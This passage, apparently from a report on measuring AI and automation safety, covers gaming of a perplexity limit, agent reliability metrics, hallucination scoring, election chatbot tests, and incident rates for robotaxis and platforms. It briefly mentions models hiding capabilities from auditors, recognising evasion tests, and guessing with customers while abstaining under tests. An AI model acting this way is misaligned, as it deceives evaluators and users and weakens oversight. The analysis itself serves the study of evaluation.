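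Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the number. Developers usually want a score to look better than it should, but under this limit they would want it to look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. A company might do this more subtly by training its model to give a one-in-a-million probability to rare words that make up 1% of the test text. This would add about 0.13 to the loss, so a model with a true loss of 0.80 would appear to have a loss of 0.93, most of the way back to GPT-3.5's.

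Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their figures, because developers split text into tokens, the pieces a model reads, in different ways. If a passage produces a total loss of 1,000, a model that divides it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, and one that divides it into 800 has a loss of 1.25, although they predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test texts. Detecting deliberate tricks would take more work, because auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

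The third objection is that a limit would lead companies that could not improve pretraining to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own training environments contributed to some recent incidents. The shift to reinforcement learning would be an example of Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of the unmeasured task, except that here the unmeasured activity may be the more dangerous one.

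The two sides agree more than this exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" and, according to Larsen and colleagues, listed the neglect of later training among the proposal's problems. Kaplan also wants to track loss, along with a model's ability after all its training, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is a strong argument against a limit on loss alone, but not against using loss as one of several limits if another covers reinforcement learning.

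However, Kaplan's additions would bring back the problems of ordinary safety tests. Developers can train for the tests behind an ability index, and a model that recognises a test of evasion may not show what it can do. Loss is a narrower measure but depends less on anyone's judgement. Larsen and colleagues would prefer other ways of slowing AI development, but they favour adopting the perplexity limit even in its present form if a reasonable third party, which Pachocki's essay does not name, decides who has complied.

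## Measures of reliability

Safety tests mostly look for things that a model should never do. Most users have a more ordinary worry, which is that the system will get a legitimate job wrong. An airline that lets an AI agent handle refunds and rebookings could measure its reliability in at least five ways:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of tasks the system gets right | The agent handles 90 of 100 requests correctly |
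| Consistency | How far repeated runs of the same task end the same way | The same refund request succeeds on Monday and on Tuesday |
| Robustness to rewording | How well accuracy holds up when the request is the same but the words differ | "Cancel my flight" and "I can't travel after all" get the same result |
| Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers | Of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% are right |
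| Error severity | How much damage the failures do | The agent refunds €5 too little, or cancels the wrong family's holiday |

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, complain that tests of agents typically report only accuracy, as one figure from a single run. Two AI agents serving an airline's customers can both be 90% accurate even if one fails with a random tenth of customers and the other fails with every group booking and nobody else. The airline could send group bookings to its staff and trust the second agent with the rest, but it would have to check everything the first agent did.

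### Eight runs in a row

If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and its runs are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The same calculation applies to a job with eight steps that must all go right. This measure suits an airline that needs its agent to work every time, but not a test of chatbot jailbreaks, where an attacker needs only one success in many attempts.

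pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. For this agent, pass^8 is 43% and pass@8 is over 99.9%. A programmer who can test eight drafts of some code and keep one that works may reasonably care about pass@8, but a passenger gets only one attempt.

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by running each task several times and averaging this quantity over all the tasks:

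(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the task succeeds. The result is 1 if a task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Three agents with the same accuracy can therefore look quite different:

| How the failures fall | Accuracy | All eight runs succeed | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 43% | 0.64 |
| Half the tasks always succeed, and half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | 58% | 0.68 |
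| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, and the tenth always fails | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the consistency score means little unless accuracy is reported with it. The score also tends to rise when each task is run fewer times, so a company could improve its score by testing less. With one run per task, every agent scores 1, because p can only be 0 or 1. An agent that succeeds half the time at every task should score 0, but it would score 0.5 on average with two runs per task, 0.2 with five and 0.05 with twenty.

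### Rewording, confidence and damage

To measure robustness to rewording, Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.90, while one that drops from 40% to 38% scores 0.95 despite being much less accurate. The ratio can also hide changes that cancel out. If rewording makes ten tasks fail and ten others succeed, the score stays at 1, even though the wording changed the outcome of 20 tasks.

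Calibration is easy to satisfy in a useless way. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. The first states 60% confidence every time. The second states 90% on half of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% on the other half, of which 15 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a user decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one. They combine the two properties in a score based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts:

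1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first model scores 0.76 and the second 0.85. A model can't expect to gain by overstating its confidence on this measure. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, stating 20% gives an expected score of 0.84 and stating 90% gives 0.35.

A language model judges severity by checking whether the agent broke any rules and rating the worst breach in each task as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The harm score is 1 minus the average rating among the tasks with a breach. If an agent commits minor breaches in eight of 1,000 tasks and serious ones in two, its harm score is 0.6. If engineers fix all eight minor breaches, the score falls to 0 because only the serious ones remain. Multiplying the average severity by the share of tasks with a breach before subtracting from 1 avoids this, and the agent's score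 rises from 0.996 to 0.998. But an agent that commits minor breaches in 4% of tasks then gets the same 0.99 as one that commits serious breaches in 1%. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare disasters.

### Fifteen models over two years

The full set has twelve measures, including how well agents cope with software faults and changed data formats, and how much their costs and sequences of actions vary between runs. Rabanser and colleagues applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The benchmarks were GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as web research, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times, then again with five paraphrases of the instructions, and rated its own confidence when it finished.

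Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little. There were moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The separate measures moved in different directions:

| Measure | Change in recent models |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Still low, and smaller models often match or beat larger ones |
| Robustness to rewording | Modest improvement in the latest models, with large differences between models |
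| Calibration | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | Generally better on τ-bench, but no clear gain on GAIA and worse in some of the newest models |
| Rule-breaking on τ-bench | Much rarer, with wrong charges and refunds the most common kind |

Part of the plateau may come from how the researchers built the overall score. Most models already handle faults and changed formats nearly as well as possible, so those parts of the average have little room to rise. The score also penalises an agent for reaching the same correct result by a different route. An auditor might want identical steps every time, but a customer who gets the right refund probably doesn't care, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that users of the score may leave this part out. The score's design does less to explain the weak results on outcome consistency.

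The tests also cover a narrow range of work. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so only 26 remained, each worth nearly 4 percentage points of accuracy. Including the faulty tasks made agents look more overconfident, because the answer key marked some of their confident, correct answers wrong. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results may not hold for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for reliability scores without fixing what causes the failures.

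### When the scoring rewards a guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. A hallucination rate, like any other rate, depends on its denominator, so a company could report several different rates from the same results. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 70 correctly and 10 wrongly, and says "I don't know" to the other 20. Its wrong answers are 10% of the questions, 12.5% of the answers it gave, and 33% of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

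*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring accuracy encourages hallucination. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3, or −2.2, so abstaining is better. In general, if a wrong answer loses c points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(c + 1), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 points.

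The effect on a leaderboard can be large. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions, and one of them guesses at the other 30 with a 20% success rate:

| | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong | 0 | 24 |
| Score with no penalty | 70 | 76 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 70 | 4 |

A developer that trains its models to do well on a test with no penalty for wrong answers will tend to get a model that guesses when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, want the best-known benchmarks to be scored differently. They think a few extra hallucination tests would achieve little while so many others reward guessing.

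This remedy requires a judgement about how bad errors are, and no single penalty suits every use. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, a model that answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right scores −20, which is worse than a model that answers none. That might be sensible for drug doses but not for suggesting titles for a novel. Developers could also lobby for whichever penalty ranks their model highest.

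The remedy also works only if models are less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. A model that is 60% confident in everything, and right 60% of the time, would score best by abstaining from every question, and its users would lose 60 correct answers in every 100. The mixed results on discrimination suggest this is a real difficulty. Even a model with good discrimination might learn to abstain only when a test announces a penalty, and keep guessing with customers.

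Besides benchmarks, training also contributes to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and that using language models as graders makes this worse. Some errors begin earlier, in pretraining. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that models which predict text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues extend that work, reasoning that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

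These objections show that new scoring would not eliminate hallucination, but they don't justify treating a wrong answer as no worse than an admission of ignorance. Developers could avoid much of the argument about penalties by publishing separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and unanswered questions. A hospital and a publisher could then each choose its own penalty for wrong answers.

### Seven chatbots and the midterms

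A test before the US midterm elections of November 2026 shows how much an accuracy figure can depend on how testers access the model. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe the test in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it from the consultancy Dewey Digital. The researchers took common voter questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search.

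In an October sample, 13.9% of chatbot answers on voting logistics, such as registration deadlines, were outdated or inaccurate. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covered the findings for NPR the day before the election. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies.

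Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through its API, which developers use to send requests to a model. The non-profit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle. A company's own website can add standing instructions, filters and web searches that the API leaves to the developer. A team that tested chatbots for an earlier election acknowledged in *AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) that the two routes sometimes give different answers, and AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, says API access alone doesn't allow fully realistic investigations. If half of Claude's answers came through the API, an overall error rate of one in three could mean 33% on both routes, or 50% through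 the API and 17% on the website. The non-profit's comparison points to the first, but outsiders would need both error rates, and the number of answers behind each, to be sure. The API figure would still matter to people who use other companies' products built on Claude.

The other replies addressed the logistics figures less directly. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, which neither confirms nor disputes the old rate. OpenAI objected to an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response", which seems to refer to a separate test in which NPR reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, some of which said the user was in a hurry, four produced lists of candidates for some of the imaginary voters. The test shows that a single refusal is weak evidence of a consistent policy, though OpenAI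 is right that it doesn't show how often ordinary users get such lists. Anthropic said that requests for voting advice appeared in about 0.01% of Claude's US conversations in one September week, but that figure does not cover questions about deadlines.

The definition of an error mattered at least as much as the access route. Three tests in 2026 each produced a high and a low figure:

| Test | Broader definition | Narrower definition |
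|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting logistics | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate | 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline |
| ISD, general voting questions in English | 29% incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 12% could mislead a voter |
| Forum AI, election questions | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | Nearly 36% contained a factual error |

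The second row comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) by ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, and the third from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The tests used different questions and chatbots, so the rows are not comparable. Comparing the columns shows why severity needs its own figure. ISD's broader category includes both correct answers that left out useful details and two answers in which Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day.

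Unanswered questions also complicate the comparison. In the non-profit's test, 32% of Spanish answers about voting were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A chatbot that answers fewer questions has fewer chances to be wrong, so it could have a lower error rate in Spanish while helping fewer Spanish speakers vote.

### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

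The EU's AI Act will require some companies to give their customers accuracy figures. Article 15 says that a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must declare the system's accuracy levels and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also state how robust users can expect the system to be, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy or robustness.

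This duty does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, moving the date for most stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk systems built into products is now 2 August 2028 (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). One reason for the delay was to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that set out how to meet the Act's requirements in practice.

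Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and does not name the metrics. The provider of a hiring tool might declare that it is 90% accurate without saying whether the same candidate would get the same result twice. The requirement to perform consistently gives regulators some grounds to object, but it could mean that accuracy must stay stable over the years, not that one applicant must get the same answer each time. The standards could settle this by specifying tests with repeated runs and reworded inputs. Otherwise, an employer that wants those test results will have to ask for them in its contract.

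## Rates of incidents and harm in use

The operator of a deployed system can calculate an incident rate by dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use. Robotaxis have the best-developed incident rates because governments and insurers were counting car crashes long before cars could drive themselves.

The definition of a crash can decide whether a robotaxi looks safer or more dangerous than a human driver. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared human drivers with the driverless cars of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had 372 reported crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per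 million miles, so Waymo's cars seem to have crashed about 80% more often.

But the human figure covers only crashes that reached police records, while Waymo had to report almost any contact to the government. The researchers read the account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 64 of the 372 definitely or possibly qualified, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate.

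Every harm rate depends on five choices, and each can move the result:

| Choice | In the robotaxi case | What can lower the rate without making anyone safer |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Any contact, or only crashes worth reporting to the police | A higher damage threshold |
| Detection | Sensors record scrapes that a person might miss | Weaker monitoring |
| Duty to report | The law covers some crashes and some operators | Moving cars into a category with fewer duties |
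| Denominator | Miles, trips or miles with passengers | Adding easy or empty miles |
| Comparison group | All local drivers, or only sober and attentive ones | Choosing worse drivers (this lowers the rate only relative to people) |

### What the federal order counts

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of impact. Without that window, companies could leave out crashes in which the software switched itself off just before impact. In 2021, a Pony.AI test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its software shutting down. A rounding error caused the shutdown, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), but a company could deliberately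 program its software to shut down before a crash.

In June 2025 NHTSA added a property damage threshold to its crash-reporting order, close to the level at which drivers must report a crash to the police. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22% of the earlier incidents, across all companies, might have merited a police report. If the new threshold matched their test exactly, a fleet that used to file 100 reports a month would now file 22 without driving any better. A chart of total reports that runs through June 2025 is therefore misleading. Waymo (2025) states in its release notes that its data for that month came from files under both versions of the order. Its main comparisons should be affected less, because they count injuries and airbag deployments, which companies must report whatever the damage.

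The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other operators publish little or none, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for those operators. The California State Assembly paper counts 927 crashes reported to NHTSA in the 12 months before June 2026. A higher number next year could mean worse driving or more cars.

A duty to report also relies on companies telling the truth. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. California withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging.

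### Why California gave up on disengagements

For about a decade, the best-known figure for self-driving cars was miles per disengagement. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off autonomous mode because the technology had failed or safe operation required it. Companies testing cars in California had to report disengagements every year, and journalists ranked the companies by the results.

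The easiest way for a company to improve its disengagement rate was to test on easier roads. Suppose a company drives 10,000 miles in central San Francisco with 20 disengagements, or one every 500 miles. If it adds 90,000 miles on quiet suburban streets with nine more disengagements, its rate improves to about one every 3,450 miles, even though the software is the same. The company also decided which takeovers counted as "required" for safety. A test driver who took over early as a precaution could make the rate worse, so a manager who wanted a good ranking had a reason to tell drivers to wait. The reporting duty covered only cars under testing permits, so the figures excluded a company's commercial robotaxis.

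*Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018), by the US research organisation RAND, proposed that a good measure should be valid, feasible, reliable and non-manipulatable. Disengagements were feasible to count, since test cars log them automatically, but they did badly on the other three requirements. Their validity was poor because they were only weakly linked to crashes, and their reliability was poor because two companies could classify the same takeover differently. They were also easy to manipulate, since a company could improve its number by changing routes or instructions.

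Developers were making similar complaints by 2020, according to FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020). They had an obvious interest in dropping an embarrassing statistic, but they were right about this one. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) eventually agreed. In the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it explains that many disengagements happen for routine or discretionary reasons that have little to do with safety. The new rules, which it announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) on 28 April, replace them with more specific events:

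| Report | What counts |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely |
| Hard braking (testing permits only) | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more |
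| Crashes | Whatever the June 2025 federal order covers, even if NHTSA later withdraws the order |
| Miles | Distance driven, every month |

The California State Assembly paper notes that stranded robotaxis had become common, but the DMV knew of them only from social media and the news. Companies must now file immobilisation reports that include how long each stop lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks.

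Some of the old weaknesses remain. The company still decides whether a test driver took over because of a malfunction or out of caution. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes and then frees itself on advice from remote staff would apparently not count as immobilised, because the staff did not drive it. The braking rule leaves out slow streets, although 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was 25 mph or less. The DMV's reason is that sudden braking is more dangerous at higher speeds, and that recording every cautious stop would make careful software look bad.

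### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo updates its own comparison every quarter. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same cities, it reports:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
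| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. A car that brakes suddenly and gets hit from behind is rarely legally at fault, so a rate of at-fault crashes would favor designs that brake too readily.

It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, for both robotaxis and human drivers. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has done as well as they did, but would look twice as bad when compared with one crash per 200 miles. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the first figure would understate the human rate by about 40%.

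The human benchmark is the hardest part to get right. Federal researchers estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Comparing its benchmarks with the human injury rates in the IIHS study gives a rough idea of how much each adjustment matters (the periods differ):

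| City | Human injury rate, IIHS | The same if 32% went unreported | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 | 0.67 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the allowance for unreported crashes explains the whole difference between the two human figures. In San Francisco it explains very little. The difference there is probably mainly because the IIHS study averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo's cars work mostly in the dense parts, where people crash more. With a benchmark of 1.87, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco would be 64% instead of 90%. Waymo's method seems fairer in principle, since a taxi in a crowded city centre should not be compared with a commuter in a suburb, but the result then depends heavily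 on Waymo's model of where crashes happen. Waymo publishes the data, so others can check it.

The weighting also causes the benchmark to change between updates. In Waymo's previous update, covering the period to March 2026, the San Francisco benchmark was 7.25. Waymo's injury rate there fell from 0.70 to 0.67 in the next quarter, but its reported advantage shrank slightly because the human benchmark fell faster.

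Critics also object to the human safety bar, which a Streetsblog USA (2026) headline calls "way too low". Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. If sober and attentive drivers crashed half as often as the average, Waymo's advantage in the IIHS study would shrink from 68% to 37%. Waymo replies that it measures its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Both comparisons are legitimate. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis should care most about the average driver they would replace, while a parent who never drinks might reasonably want the comparison with sober and attentive drivers.

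Empty cars also make Waymo's injury rate look better. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Miles driven without passengers still count in the denominator. In California, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but only 32.3 million of them with passengers. If the same share applied everywhere, its injury rate would be about 1.28 per million miles with passengers, which is 66% below the human benchmark instead of 82%. This comparison is harsh on Waymo, since human taxi drivers also cruise without passengers, but it better reflects how much passenger travel a city gets for the risk.

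Finally, the results may not carry over to other places or companies. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and both comparisons leave out motorways. None of these objections comes close to reversing the result for Waymo. The airbag comparison makes no allowance for unreported crashes and still shows an 82% reduction, and the IIHS researchers reached a similar conclusion with a different method. But they warn that reading every account by hand can't continue as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Teoh calls for better data collection to make sure the safety record lasts.

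### What zero incidents can show

Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and lists its cars as 100% better than human drivers in all three cities. The evidence for this is stronger in some of these cities than in others.

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without an incident. If the true chance of an incident is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record 5% of the time:

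(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 trials the limit is about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works for miles as well as trials:

| City | Miles without a serious-injury crash | Crashes expected at the human rate | Highest plausible rate per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
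| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, but in Atlanta, cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of a clean record. Deaths are even rarer. The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 over that distance, so cars just as dangerous would have none about a third of the time.

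A count of zero also depends on how many incidents the company detects. If its monitoring catches only half of them and it detects no incidents in 10,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 10,000. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it hasn't obtained the report by the time it publishes, so a recent count of zero may not be final. The formula also assumes that trials are independent. Ten thousand conversations with the same few testers provide much less evidence than ten thousand with different people.

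### The refinery with the good injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid spilled out through a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The year before, the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that managers had misjudged the danger of a major accident because they relied on that rate. The injury rate was also the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme.

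The rate mostly reflected falls, cuts and similar injuries. Firms can prevent many of those with gloves, handrails and reminders, but these measures don't stop a tower from overflowing. Earlier incidents had given better warnings. The Board found eight serious ones involving the same vent system between 1994 and 2004, and in six of them flammable vapour had formed a cloud at or near the ground. A cloud that drifts away without catching fire injures nobody, so it doesn't raise the injury rate. In 2010, after a recommendation from the Board, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard under which companies count leaks by size, along with near misses and failures of safety equipment.

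The same gap exists in AI. A chatbot company could halve the number of rude answers and learn nothing about the chance that its model will help someone make a weapon. Every copy of a piece of software can also fail for the same reason on the same day, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped on roads across the affected area. Such an event would barely change the average number of crashes per mile. In its new immobilisation reports, California therefore asks whether several of a company's cars were stuck at once.

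### Posts found first and posts seen

Social media companies have long published the share of harmful posts that they found before any user complained, often called the proactive rate. Prevalence is the share of all views that are views of harmful content, which staff estimate by checking a random sample of views. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a platform moves its complaint button to a less obvious menu, and in the same month its software starts to miss a new kind of abuse:

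| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts removed before a complaint | 900 | 950 |
| Harmful posts removed after a complaint | 100 | 50 |
| Proactive rate | 90% | 95% |
| Harmful posts missed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Harmful views per 10,000 | 10 | 25 |

The proactive rate improves because its denominator includes only posts the company removed. A post that nobody catches doesn't count, and a post that a million people saw before its removal counts the same as one that nobody saw.

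In 2021, Facebook was reporting that, of the hate speech it removed, it found about 97% before users complained. Internal documents leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen, included an estimate that it acted on as little as 3–5% of the hate speech on the site. Both figures could be true, because the 97% covered only hate speech that Facebook removed. Facebook replied that prevalence, the share of views that were of hate speech, mattered more and had fallen to about five in 10,000, partly because the company showed suspect posts to fewer people without removing them.

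Facebook was right that prevalence is the better measure, but it also has weaknesses. It depends on the company's definition of hate speech, and extra harmless views dilute it, as the homework conversations diluted the chatbot's harmful-answer rate. Because it is an average, it also hides differences in exposure. At five views in 10,000, a person who sees 500 posts a day would see hate speech about once every four days if it were spread evenly, but the people it targets probably see far more. Publishing prevalence by language, age group and country would show some of these differences.

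### A small share of 800 million people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress. About 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates correspond to around 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

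OpenAI also reported that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. That is a third of the figure for users, even though it covers a broader set of signs, because most people in distress also send many ordinary messages.

These figures estimate how many people need help, not how many the chatbot harmed. Many were in crisis before they typed anything, and some may have got useful help. It is also hard to choose a comparison group. About 5% of adults in US government surveys report serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, but that is an annual figure for one country, and people tell a survey and a chatbot different things. Calculating a harm rate would require counting how often ChatGPT answered such people badly. OpenAI reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%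 for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be multiplied by 1.2 million to estimate harm, because OpenAI picked those conversations for their difficulty.

OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would add 0.05 percentage points, equal to a third of the published figure.

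### When looking harder makes the number worse

A company that improves its monitoring will usually report more incidents. If it has 1,000 harmful events a year and detects 30% of them, it reports 300. If it then prevents a quarter of the events and doubles its detection rate to 60%, it reports 450, a 50% increase even though fewer harmful events occurred. Waymo has a version of this problem, since 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph, and many human drivers would not report such a minor collision.

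Two public databases of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, draw heavily on news stories, so their totals depend on what journalists choose to cover. Stanford's *AI Index* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The count has no denominator, so the rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more press interest. The databases are more useful as collections of examples than as measures of harm. A hospital, for instance, could use them to learn how software like its own has failed elsewhere.

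Laws that require companies to report incidents can discourage them from looking for any. Under California's SB 53, a developer of the most advanced models has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The EU's AI Act will give providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident, or ten if someone has died. Both deadlines begin only when the company learns of the incident, so they may never begin for a company that doesn't investigate complaints. Regulators could counter this by also requiring a minimum standard of monitoring and by penalising late discovery more heavily than prompt reporting.

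Several remedies make the number itself more honest. A company that installs a better detector can run it on last year's records and publish both years on the same basis. It can also estimate what it misses by comparing two independent ways of finding incidents, a method that ecologists use to count fish:

estimated total = (found by method A × found by method B) / found by both

If user complaints reveal 200 incidents, automatic monitoring reveals 300, and 60 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 200 × 300 / 60, or 1,000. The company has found 440 of these and missed about 560. The estimate will be too low if both methods tend to catch the same obvious cases, which is likely, but even a low estimate is better than assuming the 440 known incidents are the total.

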